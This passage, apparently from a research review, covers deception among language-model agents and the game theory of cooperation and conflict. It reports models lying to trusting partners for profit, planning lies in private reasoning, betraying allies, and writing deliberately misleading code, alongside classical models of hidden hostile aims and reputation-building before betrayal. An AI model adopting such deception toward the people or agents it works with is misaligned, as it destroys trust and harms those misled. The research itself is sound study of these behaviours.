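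This is the best evidence in these experiments that one model can profit by lying to another that trusts it. It doesn't show that GPT or Claude set out to exploit Llama, because both also announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one when they first played with each other, and the gap in earnings appeared in the first round, before any of them could have learned how Llama behaves. A habit of lying is enough to exploit any player that believes the lies. The gap was also largely specific to this game, since it was at most 0.45 in the public goods game and smaller in the others mentioned.

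Some agents did respond to one another over time. When Claude and GPT played together, they always ordered the expensive dish. In the first round, about nine in ten of their announcements were false, but by the fourth they were openly announcing the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although no one earned more than before.

### Games that require betrayal

Players don't have to lie in the diner's dilemma, but in *So Long Sucker*, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, they must form alliances that the winner eventually has to betray. A January 2026 blog post, also titled *So Long Sucker*, reports 162 games among four language models. The models could write thoughts that the others didn't see, and the author found 107 cases where these contradicted a public message. In one case, a model privately planned to eliminate the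 yellow player but told that player, "I think we can both win if we coordinate."

Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, never used the private channel in 146 games but still made proposals and promises. The author compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. The comparison is reasonable, though a model that never uses the private channel may still keep track of the truth.

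Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", then kept them. It often avoided strictly false statements, so by Sobel's definitions much of this was deception without lying. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared, and the copies proposed taking fair turns instead. The author takes this to mean that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with those it expects to reciprocate, which would require it to form some estimate of who it is playing. But each model also responds to what the others say, so four copies that all suggest taking turns may end up doing so without judging anyone's strength.

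A commenter pointed out that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception, since players could offer deals that openly include a chance of betrayal. Another found that one of the models, Kimi K2, kept making mistakes about who held which chips, so its false statements may not have been lies.

An agent that deceives because it models its opponent well should stop when deception doesn't help it win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed by making bids deceived more than 84% of the time even when the prompt did not mention deception. Explicit permission raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but agents did not win more often. In longer exchanges, strong models without a separate reasoning stage won 80% of the time when the prompt did not mention deception and 66% when it allowed deception. The extra deception looks more like a response to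 the prompt than a calculation about the rival.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Shi and colleagues found little sign in one study that models noticed they were breaking promises, but found in the other that models had often planned to break them. The prompts probably account for much of this difference. When promises were assigned, a model only had to choose an action and explain it briefly. In the planning stage, the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, so any gap between the two appeared in writing. The final prompt then reminded the agent of its plan. The results establish that current models can plan a lie and carry it out without being told to lie, but not how often they would do so if nobody asked them to plan their announcements.

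For the assigned promises, unreflective payoff-seeking is the simpler explanation because it accounts for GPT-5's exact rates without a theory of mind. It can't explain an agent that writes down a plan to take one action and announces another. Those lies were deliberate in the sense that the agent prepared them, but the plans are also model-generated text, which Shi and colleagues warn may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

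Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined that computation in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They trained simple formulas, called probes, to read facts about the game from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing a prompt. In one game, the model chose between two actions against an opponent that picked its action with fixed probabilities. A probe could estimate those probabilities from the hidden states more accurately than the model did when asked. The same was true for three of four other hidden facts, including an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker.

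So a model can carry information about its opponent that it doesn't report accurately, and it often fails to use that information. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the belief the probe read from each model. That response would have earned more than the model's own choice in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered only about a third of the distance between random choice and the best possible play. When the researchers altered the hidden states to suggest a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance. In the poker game, gpt-oss's choices did so no more often than chance. The models also strongly tended to choose whichever action was labelled "A".

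A probe shows only that the information is present, which isn't enough to make it a belief in the ordinary sense. Altering the information had a weak effect, perhaps because the model's choice depends on something more complicated than what the probe measures. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The gap was smaller in newer commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it nearly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

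These results make a model's written reasoning harder to interpret. A model may hold information about the other player without ever mentioning that player, or it may describe the player at length but choose its action for other reasons.

### Whether the games measure theory of mind

Even the record of a model's choices can be misleading. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier paper, which had credited the model Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment limited the length of each response, and Kimi often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty response. The software recorded these empty responses as defections, which happened in 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 moves.

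Their main test of bluffing is a game in which each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns points. A player who challenges a claim gains 4 points if it is a bluff and loses 2 if it is true. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and players with higher numbers claim the number they drew. Each claim from 3 to 6 is then a bluff one time in three, so a challenge gains 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points on average, and the opponent has no reason to prefer either challenging or staying quiet.

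None of the models the researchers could test followed this pattern. The models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. How often a model usually bluffs predicted what it would do next as well as, or better than, every version of equilibrium or quantal response that the researchers tried. Bluffing in this game therefore provides little evidence that the models work out what an opponent will believe.

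For one model, the bluffing rate also depended on how the game was described. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game in three ways that were meant to be equivalent. With low numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time in all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original description and about 65% with the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", but the new versions also made the range of permitted claims more prominent, so the researchers can't say which change caused the difference.

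They conclude that showing whether models respond to their opponents would require partners that follow a script. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used such partners in a game of hide-and-seek with the same structure as matching pennies. The opponents were programs with an explicit order of theory of mind, so the researchers always knew what each opponent believed about the model and how likely it was to choose either action. This let them score a model's understanding separately from its success.

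Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, learned to play better without learning to report its opponents' beliefs accurately. Before training, it lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as the seeker against a second-order opponent. After training on examples of good moves, it gained an average of 2.3. But when Xie and colleagues asked a version with similar training what its opponents believed, its answers were less accurate than always saying "50%".

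GPT-5.4 could do the reasoning when it was given the necessary information. With the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the correct probability at 96% of the points tested. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed, 52 of its 54 choices were best responses, up from 36. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from up to nine earlier rounds, and its estimates were again less accurate than always guessing 50%. Asking it to state those beliefs before predicting the opponent's next move did not reliably improve the prediction.

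The samples are small, and none of these games involves sending a message. But misleading someone in matching pennies requires this kind of estimate. GPT-5.4 could exploit a belief far more reliably when told about it than when it had to discover it. Hagendorff's burglar stories also supplied the listener's beliefs, which may be one reason models deceive so readily in written scenarios.

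## When game theory predicts cooperation and when it predicts conflict

Agents that can predict each other may use that ability to cooperate or to fight. Their choice depends partly on the game, including whether they will meet again and whether either can make a binding promise. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory for firms and states, but the mathematics is the same for any players.

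### When a threat sustains cooperation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating. If they play many rounds, either can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. The strictest version of this threat is a strategy called grim trigger. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

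Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that there will be another round, or for both. If Bob plays grim trigger and Ann always cooperates, she gets

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

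5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ ½. If she defects, she gets 2 more now but 2 less in each later round, so cooperating makes sense only if the later rounds together matter to her at least as much as the present one. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, cooperation is worth 30 to her and defection 14. If the chance is 25%, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3.

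The threat is credible in one sense, because once each player expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is a best response. But after a defection both get 1 a round, and they could get 3 by agreeing to cooperate again. If Ann expects Bob to agree to this, the threat does little to deter her. One remedy is a penance: the defector has to cooperate for one round while the other player defects, and a defector who refuses has to start the penance again. Bob gets 5 in that round rather than 3, so he has no reason to excuse her from it. Ann gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so the penance deters her if *δ* is at least two thirds.

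### What a known last round does

Suppose Ann and Bob know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, neither can threaten to retaliate later, so both defect. In round 99, they know that they will both defect in round 100 whatever happens, so threats don't work there either. The same argument applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, although experiments suggest that people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but fixed.

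The argument requires each player to be certain about the other's payoffs and reasoning. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about payoffs can make reputation matter even in games with a known end. Suppose Bob and Ann play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and Bob thinks there is a 3% chance that Ann plays grim trigger out of habit, without calculating. If he defects in the first round, he can expect at most 5 + 99 = 104 over the whole game. If he cooperates until she defects, and defects himself only in round 100, he gets 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 from the habitual Ann and at least 99 from the calculating one. His expected total is then at least about 105, so he shouldn't defect at the start. A calculating Ann therefore has good reason to behave like the habitual one until the end is near. With only ten rounds, Bob would have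 to think the chance that Ann is habitual was above about 22%.

### The folk theorem

Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Under the folk theorem, patient players in an endlessly repeated game can reach any combination of average payoffs that the game allows in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version in which it is also in the players' interest to punish those who deviate. This version always holds for two players, but with more players it needs a technical condition that allows the group to reward those who punish.

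Ann might defect in every third round while Bob always cooperates. She averages 3.67 and he averages 2, which he accepts because permanent defection would give him only 1. Or they might take turns to defect and average 2.5 each. Taking turns needs a discount factor of only one quarter, so some players who are too impatient to sustain cooperation in every round could still do it. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient they are.

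Rasmusen restates the folk theorem in terms of observed outcomes. If the players are patient enough, almost any finite record of moves fits some equilibrium, so the theorem rules out very little. Uncertainty about the other player doesn't narrow the predictions much. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game with a known end, different small doubts about the other player lead to different outcomes, and the right choice of doubt can produce any outcome in the folk theorem. A forecaster who knows only that two players are patient and will keep meeting can say that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely.

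### Reputation and the hidden enemy

A player can also use a good record to prepare a betrayal, as the hostile sender does in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is an enemy or a friend who wants the same things.

Suppose an informant tells a merchant which of two roads is safe, first for a cargo worth 10 and then for one worth 100. The merchant gains the value of the cargo if he takes the safe road and loses it if he doesn't. He thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the informant is a friend. An enemy gains whatever the merchant loses, and loses whatever he gains. If an enemy lies about the first cargo, it gains 10, but the merchant finds out and ignores its later advice. If it tells the truth first, it loses 10 and then gains 100 by lying about the second cargo. An enemy therefore tells the truth about the first cargo as long as the second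 is worth more than twice as much.

The merchant has good reason to follow the advice about the second cargo. He knows an enemy would have told the truth about the first, so the honest report leaves his estimate at 0.8. Following the advice is still worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 to him on average.

In other cases, good behaviour does raise the observer's confidence. In Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), a board fills a post, such as chair of a union branch, in each of five periods. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. If he doesn't, his payoffs are as follows.

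| | Board appoints him | Board appoints the safe candidate |
|---|---|---|
| He follows the board's policy | 2 | 0 |
| He follows his own policy | 3 | 1 |

In a single period, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five periods, there is an equilibrium in which it appoints the able candidate at once, and he follows its policy for the first three periods whatever his real aims are. In the fourth, a candidate with hostile aims follows it with probability 1/2. If he follows it, the board's belief that he is on its side rises from 1/3 to 1/2 by Bayes' rule, which is just high enough for the board to appoint him for the last period, when he acts on his real aims.

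The hostile candidate earns 10 in total by hiding his aims, compared with 5 if the board had known them from the start. The board also gains, averaging about 3.9 over the five periods even when he is hostile, compared with the 2.5 that the safe candidate would have brought it.

An agent can gain as much by pretending to be ignorant as by pretending to be friendly. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy leaves her secret information unused for a while, so that her target believes she has none and acts more openly. Eventually the temptation to use it becomes too great, and using it reveals that she has it.

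The merchant's informant stayed honest because more was at stake later, and people can arrange a relationship to have this effect. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse advice to someone who may have hidden aims. If those aims could differ greatly from the adviser's, both do best by starting with unimportant decisions and moving on to important ones. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow.

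Concern for reputation can also make an honest person lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of an investor who suspects that a financial adviser may be trying to get rid of a stock. A crooked adviser recommends the stock more often than an honest one, so recommending it damages an adviser's reputation even if the stock then does well. An honest adviser who wants the investor to trust her later advice may therefore warn him off a stock she thinks is good. Morris proves that if she cares enough about her future influence, her present advice conveys no information.

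### Why rational opponents fight

Fighting destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states don't agree to the result they expect from a war and avoid the destruction. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, that fighting would destroy resources worth 10 on each side, and that B would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B and 40 − 10 = 30 to A, so any deal that gives B between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if both sides lose something by fighting, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling. He gives three reasons why rational opponents might still fail to agree: they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they can't commit to keeping a deal, or they can't divide the prize.

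To see how private information leads to war, suppose B might instead be weak, with only a 0.3 probability of winning, so that fighting would be worth 20 to it. B knows its own strength, but A doesn't. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A can offer 50, which B would accept whether it is strong or weak, or 20, which B would accept only if it is weak.

| | A offers 50 | A offers 20 |
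|---|---|---|
| B is strong | A keeps 50 | They fight, and A gets 40 − 10 = 30 |
| B is weak | A keeps 50 | A keeps 80 |

If B is strong with probability *s*, the low offer gives A an average of 80(1 − *s*) + 30*s* = 80 − 50*s*. This is more than 50 whenever *s* is below 0.6. At *s* = 0.4, A averages 60 by offering 20, and the two sides fight 40% of the time. Accepting this risk of war is rational for A because the low offer usually works.

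A could avoid the risk if it knew B's strength, so one might expect a strong B to say that it is strong. But if A offered 50 to any B that made this claim, a weak B would make it too and gain 30. The claim tells A nothing. A still puts the probability of strength at 0.4, still offers 20, and still ends up fighting a strong B that told the truth. Fearon proves this more generally: when B's announcement costs nothing, it changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war. (His proof covers equilibria in which A doesn't choose its demand at random.)

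If B could not lie, A would offer 50 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one, and they would never fight. A would average 68 instead of 60, and B would be no worse off. The possibility of deception therefore causes the war, even though A would not believe a lie.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would give it whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg. Germany's chancellor hid how strongly his government backed Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a firm warning until late in the crisis.

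Sometimes a side can't convince its opponent of its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan even odds of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about that army, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have made the attack less likely to succeed.

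As with schooling in Spence's model, an action can make a claim convincing if bluffers are less willing to take it. States mobilise troops, for example, or make public threats that their leaders would be embarrassed to back down from. A less determined state is less willing to risk war, so a state may increase the danger of war to show that it is serious. In the example, however, a strong B wouldn't give up anything to prove its strength, because A would respond by offering 50, which is no more than B expects from fighting.

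It is less clear how often secret information, rather than poor reasoning, leads real leaders to misjudge each other's strength. A rational leader who meets unexpected resistance in negotiations should conclude that the other side may be stronger than it looked. Fearon knew of no international crisis in which a leader had clearly done this, although leaders often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that poor reasoning may explain more disagreements about military strength than secret information does.

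### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them can't be trusted to keep a bargain. Suppose the prize is now 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war in the first year takes both years' prizes. B would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year, because A is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this year, and next year A will offer only 10, which is what fighting will then be worth to B. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110 to B, so B attacks.

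Both would have preferred a deal in which B got 70 each year. B's total would be 140 and A's 60, compared with 130 and 50 from fighting. But B knows that once A is stronger, it will have no reason to give B 70 in the second year. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not necessarily because it expects an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, and Russia could not commit itself to future restraint in the Balkans. A rising state can sometimes avoid such a war by giving up some of the territory or weapons that make it stronger.

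A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If the two sides are again dividing a single prize of 100, and each would win with probability 0.65 by attacking first, then attacking is worth 55 to either of them, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, however much they care about the future, because the threat that kept Ann and Bob cooperating works only if the victim of a defection survives to punish it.

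Fearon doubts that this reasoning often leads to war by itself, since European states had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages probably narrow the range of possible deals instead, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

### Prizes that can't be divided

If a dispute allows only all-or-nothing outcomes, such as when two families each want their own candidate on the same throne, there may be no peaceful outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three causes of war, because states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

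*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a lottery based on a simulated war. The two sides run a simulator that they both trust and give the whole prize to the simulated winner. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a real war costs each side 10, and B would win with probability 0.6. B then expects 60 from the lottery and 50 from a war, while A expects 40 and 30. The idea comes from Powell (2006), who argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result but could still expect 50 from a real war, so the lottery prevents a war only if the loser is bound to accept the result.

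The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the costs of peace to Fearon's list. If two states have to keep large armies for years to deter each other, a war that settled their dispute could be cheaper for both.

### Chicken and the rush to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton gives these payoffs, with Ann's listed first.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
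|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this game, Ann should do the opposite of what Bob does, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma she should defect whatever he does. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. It also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If Bob drives on with probability *q*, swerving gives Ann −*q* and driving on gives her (1 − *q*) − 10*q*. These are equal when *q* is one tenth, and if both drivers drive on with that probability, they crash in one game in a hundred on average.

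Ann can do better by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see it. Bob then knows she can't swerve, so he has to, and she gets 1 because she gave up her ability to choose. But Bob can do the same, and if each throws out the wheel before noticing that the other has, they are certain to crash. Clifton calls this rush to be first a commitment race.

The same temptation exists in bargaining. Suppose A knows that B is weak, so A would offer 20. If B could first bind itself to fight for anything less than 39, A would offer 39, because keeping 61 is slightly better than the 60 it expects from fighting. A would also like to bind itself to offer no more than 20. If both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, they fight over a prize they could have divided, even though neither has private information about strength.

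In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling distinguishes two ways of deceiving someone in a negotiation. A buyer can lie about facts, such as his income, or he can use purely tactical deception, such as pretending that an offer is final when he would pay more. Bob shouldn't believe Ann if she only says she has thrown out the wheel, for the same reason that A shouldn't believe B's claim to be strong. She has to let him see it. Greater transparency can therefore make commitment races worse, because players have more reason to commit when others can see them do it. Clifton notes that transparency can also help, because a player who sees the other preparing to commit may be able to prevent it or avoid making a conflicting commitment.

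### What a forecast requires

Small changes in payoffs can turn one game into another. If a player who defects against a cooperator in Ann and Bob's prisoner's dilemma gets 2 instead of 5, the game becomes what Clifton and others call a stag hunt. Cooperating is then the best response to cooperation, and Ann should cooperate even in a single round if she thinks Bob is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the 5 stays but mutual defection pays −1 instead of 1, the game becomes a form of Chicken, and each player would like to commit to defecting. Payoffs also matter when the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If mutual defection paid 2, grim trigger would need a discount factor of at least two thirds, instead of one half, to sustain cooperation.

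An analyst also has to know what the players know. Salonen and Wiberg list what complete information would involve: who the players are, what each can do, how the outcome depends on their choices, what each prefers, and that everyone knows all this. In repeated games, whether players can see what the others did also matters. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), newcomers can see whether a player has kept its word, but even an honest player sometimes can't do what it announced, so a broken promise is weaker evidence of bad faith.

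What one side believes about the other can matter as much as the facts. In the bargaining example, if A thinks B is strong with probability 0.59, it offers 20, and they fight whenever B is strong. If A's estimate is 0.61, it offers 50 and they never fight. An outsider would need to know A's estimate very accurately to predict which will happen. Fearon accepts a related criticism of his theory, that secrets and unenforceable promises are always present between states and so can't by themselves explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. Explaining that requires details such as how fast the balance of power is shifting and what a war would cost.

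As for the horizon, what counts is what the players believe about when the game will end, including what each thinks the other believes.

Even with all of this information, the analyst may find several equilibria, as in Chicken and most repeated games, and then needs another reason to expect one of them, such as a custom or a visible first move. The players may also not be in equilibrium. If A took B's words literally, as a level-0 receiver does, it would offer 50 to every B that claimed to be strong. There would be no war, and A would keep 50 instead of averaging 60.

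## What changes when the players are programs

Bob couldn't take Ann's word that she had thrown out her steering wheel, but if the drivers were programs that could read each other's code, he could check. Clifton thinks AI systems may differ from people in how firmly they can commit themselves, how well they can model one another, and whether they can modify themselves or build successors. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, add that software is easy to copy, so a program may well end up playing against a copy of itself.

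Suppose Ann's program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The copy will make the same move, so cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1. Under evidential decision theory, the program should cooperate, because it can then expect the better result. Causal decision theory favors defecting, because the program's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and defecting brings more whichever move the copy makes. Philosophers have argued about this conflict since 1969. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, the debate gives little guidance on how to build a program that learns to cooperate with its copies.

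Programs can also give up options in a way that others can check. In what Conitzer and Oesterheld call disarmament, two players take turns deleting actions, and each confirms the other's last deletion before making the next. This can fail if one side does better by stopping early. But if the players can also delete the option of choosing at random, which is more natural with code than with people, cooperation is always possible.

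Such methods would matter even if every program had almost exactly the aims that people wanted. In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two agents each provide half of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, 0 for the other, and 2 for each if they tie. When both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Either agent can gain in the same way from a tie at any level above zero, so the only equilibrium is zero quality, where each gets 2. With more levels of quality, the same thing happens even if the bonus is tiny compared with the highest possible quality.

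### A program that cooperates with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how readable code can make cooperation an equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Bob no longer choose moves. Each writes a program, the programs receive each other's text, and each then outputs a move. Suppose both submit this program:

*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

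The texts match, so both programs cooperate and Ann and Bob get 3 each. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Ann, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The payoffs haven't changed, and defecting is still the better reply to any fixed move, but Ann's move now depends on the program Bob submits.

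Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for games played once. A program equilibrium can achieve any payoffs that players could get by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For example, the shared program could have Ann defect with probability one third and Bob always cooperate, a lopsided arrangement that patient players could also sustain in a repeated game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so readable code allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

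The matching program is also fragile. If Bob's version has one extra space, both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charities that use AI systems to manage their funds. Each system would have code for its own charity's causes, so the texts would never match even if both were willing to cooperate.

### Proving or simulating what the other will do

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. One way to do this is to search for a proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program of this kind called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit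 it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself, and both copies find that proof.

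What a program does by default, when it can't find a proof, can decide the outcome. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, while DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by showing that when the two play each other, DupocBot always defects and CupodBot always cooperates. The programs are mirror images, so swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns any valid proof into another of the same length. Either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, and each program falls back on its default. DupocBot exploits CupodBot even though CupodBot can read its code, because CupodBot can't find a short enough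 proof that DupocBot will defect.

The other approach is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. If both programs do this, Ann's runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small chance of stopping. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, the program works as follows:

1. With probability 1%, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
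2. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last. The chain is 100 programs long on average, and fewer than one chain in 20,000 is longer than 1,000. The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that simulated it copies that move, and each earlier program does the same, so both players always cooperate.

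If Bob submits a program that always defects, Ann's program defects 99% of the time, and he averages 1.04. If his program cooperates half the time, he averages about 2.27. He gets the full 3 only by always cooperating, so he has no reason to switch. Oesterheld compares Ann's program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, except that Ann's program gets the move it copies from a simulation.

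*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, points out that programs of this type treat any two opponents that act the same in the same way, so an extra space in the code does no harm. The programs are slow, however, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects. Reducing the chance of unconditional cooperation from 1% to 0.1% would leave less for a defector to exploit but make the average chain of simulations ten times as long.

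### Language models that read code

Arbitrary programs are much harder to analyse than these examples. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random. Language models may do better, because they can often tell roughly what a program does without running it or proving anything about it.

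*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced strategy names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness. The task is easier than DupocBot's, since the opponent here never reacts.

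In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each pair met ten times, for ten rounds each time. Before rewriting its program, an agent could read the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and one in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt an opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour.

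The agents told to deceive were the only ones that often wrote code that seemed designed to mislead a reader, but they did not clearly outscore their opponents. The agents told to play fair lost a moderate amount to both the deceptive agents and the pure payoff-maximisers. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, the payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of fair agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

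The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first meeting and later relied more on the history of play, which they could have used without seeing any code. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its setting suggests. It also used only one base model, and another model, GPT-4o, was used to classify programs as misleading.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player is the dictator and either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. A language model reads both strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Payoffs are logarithmic, so the dictator loses only about a fifth as much by sharing as the recipient gains. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. The table shows the top three and the bottom two.

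| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Two other models made the same decision as the original in 96% and 98% of the 81 cases, so the results don't depend much on the choice of model. They do depend on how models resolve circular rules. When Mirror meets its copy, sharing and taking both fit its rule. The model acting as referee chose sharing and compared the rule to tit for tat. Mirror's cooperation with its copy therefore depends on the referee's choice, rather than following from a theorem as DupocBot's does.

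Programs that could predict each other exactly didn't always cooperate either. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players, and Chivalry takes from any program that would take from Generous. The coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, even though both are designed to reward cooperation and punish greed.

### When prediction is a handicap

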